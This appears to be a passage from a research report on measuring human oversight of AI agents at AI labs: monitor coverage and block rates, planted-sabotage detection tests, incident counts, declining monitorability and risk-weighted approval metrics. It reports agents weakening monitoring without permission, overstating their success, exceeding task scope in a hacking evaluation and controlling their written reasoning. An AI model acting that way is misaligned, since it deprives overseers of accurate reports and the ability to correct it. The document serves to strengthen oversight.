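| Coverage | Actions that a monitor examined ÷ all agent actions | 9.5 million of 10 million, or 95% |
| Checks before the action | Actions examined before they ran ÷ all examined actions | 7.6 million of 9.5 million, or 80% |
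| Block rate | Actions stopped ÷ actions examined before they ran | 380 of 7.6 million, or 1 in 20,000 |
| Escalation rate | Actions passed to a person ÷ all examined actions | 95 of 9.5 million, or 1 in 100,000 |
| Time until a person looks | From the monitor's alert to the moment someone opens the case | Median 2 hours, 90th percentile 31 hours |

The count of all agent actions has to come from the scheduler or the machines that agents use, because a count taken from the monitor's own log would always give 100 per cent coverage.

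Coverage also depends on what information the monitor receives. When the agent in the filter example relaunched two crashed runs with a halved batch size, each command was ordinary on its own. A monitor that examined one command at a time would have found nothing to flag, but one that also had the approved plan and the settings of the other four runs could have caught the unfair comparison. A company should say whether its monitors examine single actions or whole sessions.

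Checking an action before it happens can prevent harm, but it makes the agent wait. A later check avoids that delay and can still be useful if it comes before anyone relies on the result. If a monitor had examined the filter experiment at ten o'clock on Monday night, it would have been too late to save the computing time but early enough to stop the merge on Tuesday morning. When an action can't be undone, a late check only helps the investigation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of this kind when agents in a hacking evaluation went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before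 it resumed most of its evaluation work.

Alerts that nobody has opened yet should count in the last figure at their current age, as unfinished runs should. Otherwise, a team could improve its median by never opening the hard cases.

### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

Anthropic published measurements of this kind in September 2026, alongside an index of how much of its research AI leads. In August, roughly 30,000 agents ran at once and made over a billion decisions, of which monitors blocked about 1 in 47,000. Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), adds that the count of 30,000 covers only the company's most-used internal platform, that monitors covered all agent activity, and that people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

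These figures give a sense of how much work the monitors save. If people had spent one second on each of a billion decisions, they would have needed almost 278,000 hours, or more than 1,700 employees working full time for the month. Reviewing only the blocked actions would have taken far less:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 47,000 ≈ 21,000 blocks

21,000 blocks × 5 minutes ≈ 1,800 hours

That is the monthly work of about 11 people, which a company of Anthropic's size could afford, but the workload is hypothetical. Fifty cases a week comes to about 220 in August, or 18 hours at five minutes each. If all of those cases were blocked actions, people looked at about one in a hundred blocked actions.

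Having people review one in a hundred blocks may be enough. Many blocks are probably trivial, such as when an agent tries to open a folder it has no permission to use, and the action has already failed by the time anyone could look. But if the blocks for review are chosen badly, people will miss the serious ones. A company could check how well they are chosen by having someone read 200 random blocks each month. This would take about 17 hours and show what share of all blocks deserved a person's attention, give or take 7 percentage points.

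### Why a low block rate is ambiguous

If a monitor blocks 1 action in 47,000, the agents might rarely misbehave, or the monitor might miss most of their misbehavior. In this invented example, three companies each have a billion agent actions and 21,000 blocks.

| | Careful agents, strong monitor | Careless agents, weak monitor | Careful agents, oversensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that should be blocked | 22,000 | 400,000 | 1,000 |
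| Share of these that the monitor catches | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Correct blocks | 19,800 | 20,000 | 900 |
| False alarms | 1,200 | 1,000 | 20,100 |
| All blocks | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 2,200 | 380,000 | 100 |

Reading a sample of the blocks would identify the oversensitive monitor, because only 4 per cent of its blocks are correct. It would not distinguish the strong monitor from the weak one, because about 95 per cent of the blocks are correct at both companies.

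To do that, a company has to know how much its monitor misses. Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which an AI system, acting on instructions, tries to undermine research in a sealed-off copy of the company's working environment. The company then reports the percentage of these attempts that its oversight systems detect, overall and for each type of task. The strong monitor would score about 90 per cent and the weak one about 5. Dividing the correct blocks by the detection rate also gives an estimate of all the harmful actions, caught or not:

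20,000 ÷ 0.05 = 400,000

The estimate holds only if the planted attempts are as easy to catch as real ones. Chan and colleagues caution that a sealed-off environment is less realistic and may change how models behave. They also note that the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would misbehave without being told to. They rate the experiment's feasibility as low to moderate, mainly because the company has to build an environment that mirrors its real one.

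A company can also read a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. At the company with the weak monitor, about 1 allowed action in 2,600 is harmful, so a sample of 10,000 should contain about four harmful actions. At the company with the strong monitor, a sample of the same size would probably contain none. Reading 10,000 actions at a minute each takes 167 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to read every block. The readers have to be able to recognise a harmful action, which may mean reading what came before it.

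Park says outsiders would need published detection rates for known misbehaviour, and independent tests of the monitors, to verify Anthropic's oversight figures. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. An evaluator with that access could run the planted tests or draw the random sample without relying on the company to choose the cases. Until someone publishes such results, the rate of 1 in 47,000 is better evidence of how often the monitors intervene than of how well the agents behave.

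A block rate can also change when agents misbehave as often as before. If they begin to split each job into twice as many small decisions, the rate halves. A company should therefore also report blocks per agent-hour or per session, and repeat its planted tests whenever it changes the agents or the monitor.

### Counting incidents

Chan and colleagues' tenth proposed metric covers misbehaviour more serious than a typical blocked command. It would count incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real AI R&D, for example by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour, and record how severe each one was. A rising rate would mean the work needs more oversight. They consider the metric a promising candidate for confidential reporting to governments. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and build systems to detect them.

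A company can count only the incidents it finds. Suppose that in one quarter, two imaginary labs, Alder and Birch, report 12 incidents and none, respectively. Alder has tested its monitors and knows they catch about 60 per cent of planted attempts, so its true number is probably nearer 20. Birch has no monitors and has not looked for incidents. A regulator who ranked the labs by incident count would reward Birch for not looking, and Alder's record would appear to get worse if it bought a better monitor.

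Alder can avoid misreading its trend by keeping old logs and running the new monitor on them. If the new monitor finds 18 incidents in last quarter's logs and 17 in this quarter's, the reported rise from 12 to 17 came from better detection.

Two separate searches of the same logs can also give a rough idea of how many incidents both missed. Say a monitor finds 20 incidents, a team of people finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The monitor caught two thirds of the incidents that people found. If it also caught two thirds of all the incidents, there were about 30. The two searches together found 25, so both missed about 5. This works only if people search the logs without starting from the monitor's alerts. If both searches tend to overlook the same kinds of incident, the true number is higher.

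Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real coding sessions (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). Some sessions came from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own work. The judge looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, and for agents that overstated their success. It found severe cases of weakened oversight in 1.9 per cent of the public sessions and severe cases of overstated success in 1.8 per cent. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. Because the rates differ so much between these two groups of programmers, neither group's rates are a safe estimate for work inside an AI company.

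These rates are per session, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's rate per decision. If a session contained 200 decisions and each severe case involved only one of them, 1.9 per cent of sessions would be about 1 decision in 10,500. The same behaviour can sound common or very rare depending on the unit, so an incident report should give both rates.

### Agents are becoming harder to monitor

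Even a carefully measured detection rate goes out of date. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) define an agent as monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable. Their team at AISI has tracked the properties that make agents monitorable while testing frontier models before release. In December 2026 they reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

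OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion about one source of evidence, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models perform without written reasoning and how far they can control what it contains. Models that are better at predicting text, and some with newer designs, can do more without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models can both give a model more control over the reasoning it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

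A company's published figures might not show any of this. Its monitors could still examine every action, and its block rate could even fall, while each check revealed less. Publishing detection rates by model version would help, with separate results for monitors that rely on written reasoning and monitors that examine only actions. Detection rates for monitors that rely on written reasoning would probably drop first. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so there is little experience for judging how large a drop should cause concern.

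### When similar models write and check

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. At an AI company, the two are often versions of the same model, trained on much of the same data, so they may well share some misconceptions. If the agent in the filter example treated halving the batch size for two runs as harmless, a reviewer built on the same model might do the same.

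A second check adds less when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4 per cent. But if the second reviewer also misses three quarters of the faults that got past the first, together they miss 15 per cent, which is not much better than one reviewer alone.

A company can measure how much reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving the same work, with planted faults, to an AI reviewer from the writer's model family, one from another developer, and a few people. The specific faults each reviewer misses matter more than its overall score. A weaker reviewer that catches what the others overlook may be more useful than a stronger one that misses the same faults. An AI reviewer from another developer may still make similar mistakes, because developers train on much of the same public text.

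An employee who reviews only the cases that a monitor escalates will also miss any faults the monitor missed, however carefully she reads. She should therefore also review a random sample of runs that raised no alarm, and the company should report how many of them contained a fault.

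## Rating research work by how far the AI leads it

Launches, unsupervised runs and code reviews leave records that a company can count, but some research work leaves none. If a researcher asks an agent which of five ideas to pursue and follows its advice, there is no job in the scheduler's log and no pull request. A company can include such work by listing the kinds of tasks in its research and rating how much of each AI does. Ratings are less exact than counts, but they cover choosing and interpreting experiments as well as running them.

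### Epoch AI's tasks and levels

Anthropic rates its research on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET is too broad for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes almost everything people do at an AI company.

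Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Run", for example, covers watching training runs, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping user-facing models reliable. The researchers then rated each task from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
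| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
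| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It suggests that labs could use the list to sort records of their own AI use, and OpenAI has since done this with its agents' tokens.

### How Anthropic built its index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's levels to the company's own work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method:

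1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. The most detailed level has 378 categories, so each of these covers about 40 sampled tasks on average.
3. Claude investigated how the company carries out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

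In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5, which leaves between 64 and 74 per cent at level 3, where people still direct the work closely.

The ratings may have changed less than the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent suggests. If 25 tasks in every 100 move from level 3 to level 4 and the rest stay put, the average rises by only a quarter of a level. August's average was between 3.0 and 3.3. A company should publish the share of work at every level, because the share at level 4 alone doesn't show movement among the lower levels. Anthropic's research could have gone from mostly level 1 to mostly level 3 without changing that share.

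Outside evidence gives some support to the zero at level 5. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and examining data on AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". This finding does not rule out full autonomy in less important work.

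The index could also miss autonomous work if each category gets a single rating. Suppose agents complete 30 of the 40 tasks in a category with no human involvement and people supervise the other 10. The judge might reasonably put the category at level 4, and the results would not show that agents completed 30 of the tasks on their own.

### One set of ratings, four headlines

IT之家 gives the number of tasks and categories but not how much each category counts towards the 26 per cent. The choice can matter more than the ratings. Here is a month's work at an imaginary lab:

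| Kind of task | Level | Number of tasks | Staff hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to test | 2 | 50 | 400 | 0 |
| Write experiment code | 4 | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| Watch small training runs | 4 | 250 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Watch the main training run | 3 | 10 | 200 | 90,000 |
| Interpret results | 3 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| **Share at level 4** | 40% if each kind counts equally | 85% | 30% | 10% |

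AI leads anywhere from 10 to 85 per cent of this lab's work, although no rating differs between the columns.

When every kind of task counts equally, the result depends on how finely someone has divided the list. Epoch AI split a task when its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times, and it made finer divisions around work that needs research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. If the imaginary lab splits "choose what to test" into three tasks, all still at level 2, AI leads two of seven kinds of task instead of two of five, and the headline figure falls from 40 to 29 per cent.

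Weighting tasks by staff hours gives a task less weight the more completely agents take it over. Experiment code that would have taken people 1,000 hours to write by hand might now take 200 hours of their time, so it would count for only 200. A lab could instead use the hours people would have needed without AI, but someone would have to estimate them, and the estimates would get worse as fewer people remembered doing the work by hand.

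A company should publish the level and weight of each group of tasks so that readers can recalculate the headline figure. Staff hours are the most useful weight for measuring where people's attention goes. Computing power is better for measuring how much of the lab's hardware runs work led by an agent.

Anthropic's other figures allow a rough estimate by computing power. Park's summary reports that in one week of July, safety research used 6 per cent of the computing power for AI R&D and 12 per cent of the computing power for AI-led AI R&D. Let L be the AI-led share of all computing power for AI R&D. AI-led safety research then used 0.12 × L of the total, which can't be more than the 0.06 that all safety research used:

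0.12 × L ≤ 0.06, so L ≤ 0.5

AI led at most a little over half of Anthropic's research that week, measured by computing power and allowing for rounding. The true share could be far lower.

The same numbers imply that a GPU-hour of safety research was about twice as likely to be AI-led as a GPU-hour of other research. This matters because safety research produces some of the tests and monitors people use to oversee agents. But outsiders haven't confirmed how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had planned to check, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic stopped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

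### What "AI leads" leaves open about supervision

By definition, people supervise, correct and approve work at level 4, but the level does not show how closely they do it. The index tracks supervision only by recording what kind of role people have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) correctly says that the index does not track how good Anthropic's models are at research, but its description of the index as tracking how Anthropic divides and supervises its work is true of supervision only in this limited sense.

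Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, both report that AI leads 26 per cent of their research. Alder's reviewers still read changes carefully. Birch now has a policy document that names a supervising engineer for every project, but its changes still merge without human review. If Birch's judge relies on the policy document, both labs get a 4. A judge who looked at what the engineers did would give much of Birch's work a 5.

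The near-duplicate filter example is hard to place for the same reason. The work could belong at level 4 or level 5, depending on whether reading the agent's summary the next morning counts as supervision.

This ambiguity arises because the scale combines how much of the work AI does with how closely people direct it. The two usually change together, but one can change without the other. If a team stops checking its agents' analyses, the work moves from level 4 to level 5 even though the agents do nothing differently. A company that wanted to report nothing at level 5 could ask an employee to click "approve" on each analysis. The zero in Anthropic's results is therefore weak evidence about the quality of supervision, though nothing suggests that the company has used approvals in this way.

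It would be better to rate the two separately, or to keep Epoch AI's levels and attach measurements of oversight to them. If each run and pull request carries the label of its task category, a lab can calculate the share of launches with human sign-off, the time between human contacts and the minutes of review for all its level 4 work. The results might look like this:

| Imaginary lab's work at level 4 | February | August |
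|---|---|---|
| Share of all research | 1% | 26% |
| Launches with human sign-off | 90% | 35% |
| Time-weighted mean run | 50 minutes | 6 hours |
| Human review per change | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |

The last three rows show that people supervised each piece of research less, although the first row suggests that they had begun supervising a larger share of it. Anthropic's separate figures on its monitors can't be used in these rows because they count agents' actions across the company without dividing them by level.

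It also matters which tasks AI leads. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, says the danger in moving from "collaborates" to "leads" is that AI makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Epoch AI's definition doesn't require AI to make such decisions. An agent that writes a data-loading program from a one-sentence request is leading that task, but has no influence on the direction of the research. If AI leads 26 per cent of a lab's work, all of it in "build" and "run", people still make the lab's choices. If much of the 26 per cent were in "decide", staff might be approving research plans that they would not have thought of and can't easily judge. Results for each of the six categories would distinguish these cases.

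### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

The most obvious objection to the index is that Claude rates its own role. The judge is separate from the Claude that investigates, but similar models can make the same mistakes, and an error in the investigation can carry over into the rating.

It isn't clear which way the errors would go. Agents' summaries sometimes overstate what the agents achieved, and a judge that relied on them would rate the work too high. Slack messages could make the rating too low, since people discuss their own decisions there and may never mention the routine work an agent finished overnight. Neither source shows how closely anyone supervised the work.

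EconoTimes reports that Anthropic describes the index as an early-stage tool and acknowledges that its own models do the evaluating and that labs have no common method. According to Park, the company also held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements. The outside evaluators it plans to use would also monitor figures like these. The workshop could improve the method, but only checking individual ratings can show whether Claude applied it correctly. Park thinks outside verification would require companies to use a common method and a third party or another company's model to check the judge.

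Using AI makes sense for part of the job. Reading about 15,000 tasks at ten minutes each would take a person 2,500 hours. But people could rate all 378 detailed categories at half an hour each in 189 hours, a little more than a month's work for one employee. Anthropic could let Claude gather the evidence and have researchers from each team assign the levels, or at least have the researchers assign them every few months as a comparison.

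The comparison should cover individual ratings as well as totals. Suppose Claude and a group of researchers each rate the same 100 categories without seeing the other's answers, and both put 26 at level 4. If only 16 categories are on both lists, they disagree about 20 categories even though their totals match. The researchers' ratings have their own bias, since people may not like to admit how little of a task they still do.

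### Vague boundaries and a changing mix of work

Even a fair judge needs to know where one level ends and the next begins. Level 3 means large chunks of work "under close human direction", and level 4 means most of a task "from a high-level ask". In the filter example, the researcher wrote one paragraph and the agent proposed the six runs, which suggests level 4. If she had listed the three filter strengths herself and asked for two runs of each, a judge might have chosen level 3, even though the agent would have written the same code and launched the same jobs.

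A boundary like this can shift even if the written definition stays the same. As people get used to giving agents whole projects, a request that seemed high-level in February may seem detailed by August. Epoch AI helps by giving examples of each level in its full proposal, and suggests that internal benchmarks could make the ratings less subjective. A lab could also keep a fixed set of, say, 50 task descriptions and have the judge re-rate them with each update of the index. If those ratings rise, the judge is rating more leniently, perhaps because it is a newer model.

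The mix of work changes too. If the imaginary lab's agents write three times as much experiment code next month and nothing else changes, the share of tasks at level 4 rises from 85 to 93 per cent, even though no task has become more automated. To measure a trend, the lab should recalculate the new month's share using the old month's mix of work, and publish the result next to the ordinary figure. The gap between the two is the part of the rise that came from doing more of the work that AI already led.

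Fixed weights can't account for tasks that appear or disappear. Anthropic drew its categories from work done in July, which suits a measurement for August. Applied to February, the same list would leave out anything that people did then but had stopped doing by July. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo summarising the main findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they have other ways of communicating with each other. It also warns that future AI might make progress by routes that look nothing like today's research, which a list based on human work would miss.

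Losing that memo would be a bad sign for oversight, because people also use it to find out what happened. If a company dropped the memo from its task list as obsolete, the list would show one fewer human task but no loss of supervision. So when a company removes a task from its list, it should note whether people used that task to check or follow the research, and what they use now.

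## Giving more weight to actions that could do more harm

Suppose two changes made by AI agents merge at a lab without human approval. One corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, and the other edits the reward function, the code that scores a model's answers during training and so shapes what the model learns. An unweighted share counts each as one unapproved action. Weighting actions by computing power doesn't distinguish them either, because editing a file uses almost none.

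A mistake in training code can do more lasting damage than a mistake in documentation, which might waste ten minutes of a colleague's time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought (models' written reasoning) to the reward function. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models.

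Consequence weights are numbers that make an action count for more when its failure would do more harm. They are useful when a company can't have people approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer chains of work, and recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Weighting the share of actions that people review can show whether a company does this.

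### From a list of systems to a weight

1. List the systems that agents can change, such as documentation, experiment code, training data, the reward function, monitors and access permissions.
2. For each kind of action on each system, rate how bad a failure would be, how hard it would be to undo and how far it would reach.
3. Combine the ratings into a weight.
4. Calculate the share:

weighted unapproved share = sum of the weights of unapproved actions ÷ sum of the weights of all actions

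The list should describe systems rather than tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by the occupations they support, using O\*NET's ratings of how much decisions in each occupation matter. This works for a survey of the whole economy, but inside a lab an AI system can use the same file-editing tool to correct a typo or disable a monitor.

General lists of dangerous actions also need adapting for AI research. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reserves its strictest approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. This list doesn't include edits to reward functions, so an AI company would have to add them.

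Reversibility is the hardest of the three ratings to assign. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has four classes: no external effect, automatically reversible, reversible only with effort or compensation, and irreversible. *AURA-Eval* (2026) separates the technical question of restoring the data from the practical question of undoing the consequences. For example, an engineer can remove a faulty filter from the codebase in a minute, but that doesn't change the models already trained with it.

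People also have to notice a fault before they can undo it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore treats recovery as the chance of detecting a fault multiplied by the chance of fixing it once detected. If engineers could fix 95 per cent of the faults they found in a data pipeline but found only 10 per cent in time, they would recover from fewer than one in ten of all faults.

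The same paper estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning everything the action can reach. A consequence weight leaves out the probability because it describes what happens if the action fails. This makes weights easier to set, since harmful actions are too rare for their probability to be estimated reliably.

In this invented scheme, an action's weight is its severity (1, 2 or 5) multiplied by its reach (1, 2 or 5) and by how hard it is to undo (1, 2 or 4).

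| Action | Severity | Difficulty of undoing | Reach | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typo in the documentation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change a setting in one small experiment | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Add a filter to the shared training-data code | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Edit the reward function for the next model | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| Turn off a monitor's logging | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |

Adding the ratings would give the typo a total of 3 and the reward function a total of 14, so five typos would outweigh one change to how the next model learns.

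*AURA-Eval* and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also rate how closely people supervise an action. A company should leave that rating out of the action's weight. Otherwise the same edit would get less weight once a person had approved it, and the calculation would count the approval twice, once in the weight and once in the measure of how much people review.

A team that wants to launch quickly has a reason to underrate the harm its own systems could do. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which covers agents in finance, has the head of the business line assign each impact score and the chief risk officer countersign it. At an AI company, the team that owns a system could propose the ratings and a safety team could sign off on them.

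### One week with 10,000 actions

Suppose a lab's agents take 10,000 actions in a week. Of these, 9,900 are routine actions, each with a weight of 1, and 99 per cent of them go ahead without human approval. The other 100 are edits to training and monitoring code, each with a weight of 100, and people approve all of them.

Unweighted: 9,801 ÷ 10,000 = 98.0%

Weighted: 9,801 ÷ (9,900 × 1 + 100 × 100) = 9,801 ÷ 19,900 = 49.3%

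The next week, the work is the same but people approve only half of the serious edits.

| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Routine actions without approval | 9,801 of 9,900 | 9,801 of 9,900 |
| Serious actions without approval | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Unweighted unapproved share | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Weighted unapproved share | 49.3% | 74.4% |

A manager could easily dismiss the rise of half a point as noise, but would probably ask about a rise of 25 points.

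The weighted figure of 49.3 per cent for the first week comes entirely from routine work, which makes up about half of the total weight. All of the serious actions that week had approval.

Weighting also gives a company that wants a low figure more reason to approve actions carelessly, because approving one serious action now removes 100 from the numerator. *R-BED* credits human oversight only if someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload and the reviewer can block or reverse the action. Under a similar rule, if the lab's reviewers catch 60 per cent of planted faults in serious edits, the lab could count 40 of the 100 approved edits as unapproved, which would raise the first week's share from 49.3 to 69.4 per cent.

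### Anthropic's scores for a million tool calls

In a study of AI agents' autonomy published in February 2026, Anthropic tried to score agents' actions by risk on a large scale. The study covered Claude Code sessions as well as 998,481 tool calls (single actions) sampled at random from the public API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude.

Claude read each call in context and scored its risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant there would be no consequences if something went wrong, and a 10 meant there could be substantial harm. The autonomy score was low if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

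| Group of actions | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploy bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Check that a system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most actions were low-risk. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. But these two figures can't be combined into a weighted share, because the overlap between them is unknown. Roughly 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement and about 8,000 appeared irreversible, and anywhere from none to all of the 8,000 could be among the 270,000. A company that wants to weight its own actions has to record both approval and consequence for each action.

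People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. More complex tasks aren't always more dangerous. Writing a compiler for practice is almost harmless, but a one-line edit could switch off a monitoring system. The gap therefore doesn't show that people neglect dangerous work.

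The human-involvement figures are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. But customers may review an agent's work later in ways Anthropic can't observe. Anthropic also couldn't link calls into sessions or distinguish real actions from tests. Many of the riskiest groups, including one involving disguised backdoors planted to steal access keys, were probably security evaluations.

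The scores would also make poor weights. Anthropic treats them as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, so an action scored 6 is not necessarily twice as harmful as one scored 3. Averages can hide a rare dangerous action in a mostly harmless group. The sample covers customers' work in late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half of it software engineering, so it doesn't show how people supervise agents that edit training code inside an AI company.

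### Surveys of high-stakes decisions

Some of the most important choices in AI research can't be weighted as agent actions because a person formally makes them. An agent may compare two training recipes, recommend one and draft the memo, which a director then signs. The decision counts as fully approved, however much the agent shaped it.

Chan and colleagues propose surveying the people involved in such decisions, which include scaling up a training run, dividing computing power between teams and deploying a model. For each decision, respondents would tick what AI did:

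- generated the options that people chose from
- provided analysis that informed the decision
- drafted the memo or other documents
- made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes
- flagged a risk that changed the decision

They would also rate how crucial the AI's involvement was and describe any human oversight of it. A company could add these questions to the form people already complete when they sign off a training run.

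Suppose a lab makes 20 such decisions in a quarter, and a person signs each one. AI drafted the memo for 18 of them, and people adopted its recommendation almost unchanged in 9. Nobody had checked the analysis behind 4 of those 9 recommendations, so those 4 decisions deserve attention first.

Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, mostly because a company has to define which decisions count as high-stakes and how to assess AI's part in them. Answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Some may not know that an agent produced the chart they are looking at. A lab could compare a sample of answers with its agents' logs, and replace "How carefully did you check?" with a factual question such as "Who reran the analysis?"

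The survey doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the results alongside the rate of defects in AI-produced work, since a rise in both would be a serious concern. The answers, like incident counts, may be suitable for confidential reporting to governments.

### The choice of weights

The obvious objection to weighting is that someone made up the numbers. The worked example gives very different results if the weight of a serious action changes:

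| Weight of a serious action | People approve all serious actions | People approve half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 49.3% | 74.4% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 54.4% |

The objection is right about the level of the weighted share, since a company could choose weights that put it anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent for the same first week. But the unweighted share is not neutral either, because it counts fixing a typo and changing a reward function equally, which hardly anyone would defend.

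The direction of change depends less on the weights here, since the share rises in every row. It can still depend on them when approval becomes more common for one kind of action and less common for another. Suppose that, compared with the first week, people approve 1,000 more routine actions but miss 5 serious ones. With a weight of 100, the share falls from 49.3 to 46.7 per cent. With a weight of 1,000, it rises from 8.9 to 12.6 per cent. The two changes cancel out at a weight of 200. Publishing that break-even point would let readers decide whether one serious action matters more than 200 routine ones.

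A company should choose its weights before it collects the data. If it changes them later, it should recalculate the old figures with the new weights, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the change for better oversight.

### Small changes that add up

Low weights can also make routine work seem safer than it is. If each action has a small and independent chance *h* of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of *T* actions does so is:

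1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of the lab's 9,801 unapproved routine actions does so is 9 per cent in a week and more than 99 per cent over a year of such weeks. This calculation simplifies the real risks, since the odds change with each new model and agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake at once.

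Weights can account for small harms that add up, because 100 routine actions count as much as one serious action, but they can't account for changes that are harmful only in combination. For example, agents might make 30 edits that each lower the minimum quality score for training documents by 1 per cent. Each edit looks trivial, but together they lower the minimum by 26 per cent. ARC gives this kind of accumulation its own rating. A lab could also compare each critical system once a month with the last version that a person read, and weight the whole difference as a single action.

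### Harmless-looking actions with wide effects

Harm ratings are unreliable when nobody knows everything an action affects. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons and the logging that would have brought flagged conversations to someone's attention. The filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there.

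When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other, similar problems that it did not know about were now more likely. Nothing suggests that an agent set the flag, but an agent could make the same kind of change in seconds. A system of weights might not have caught this problem, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, so they would probably have been missing from the list of systems.

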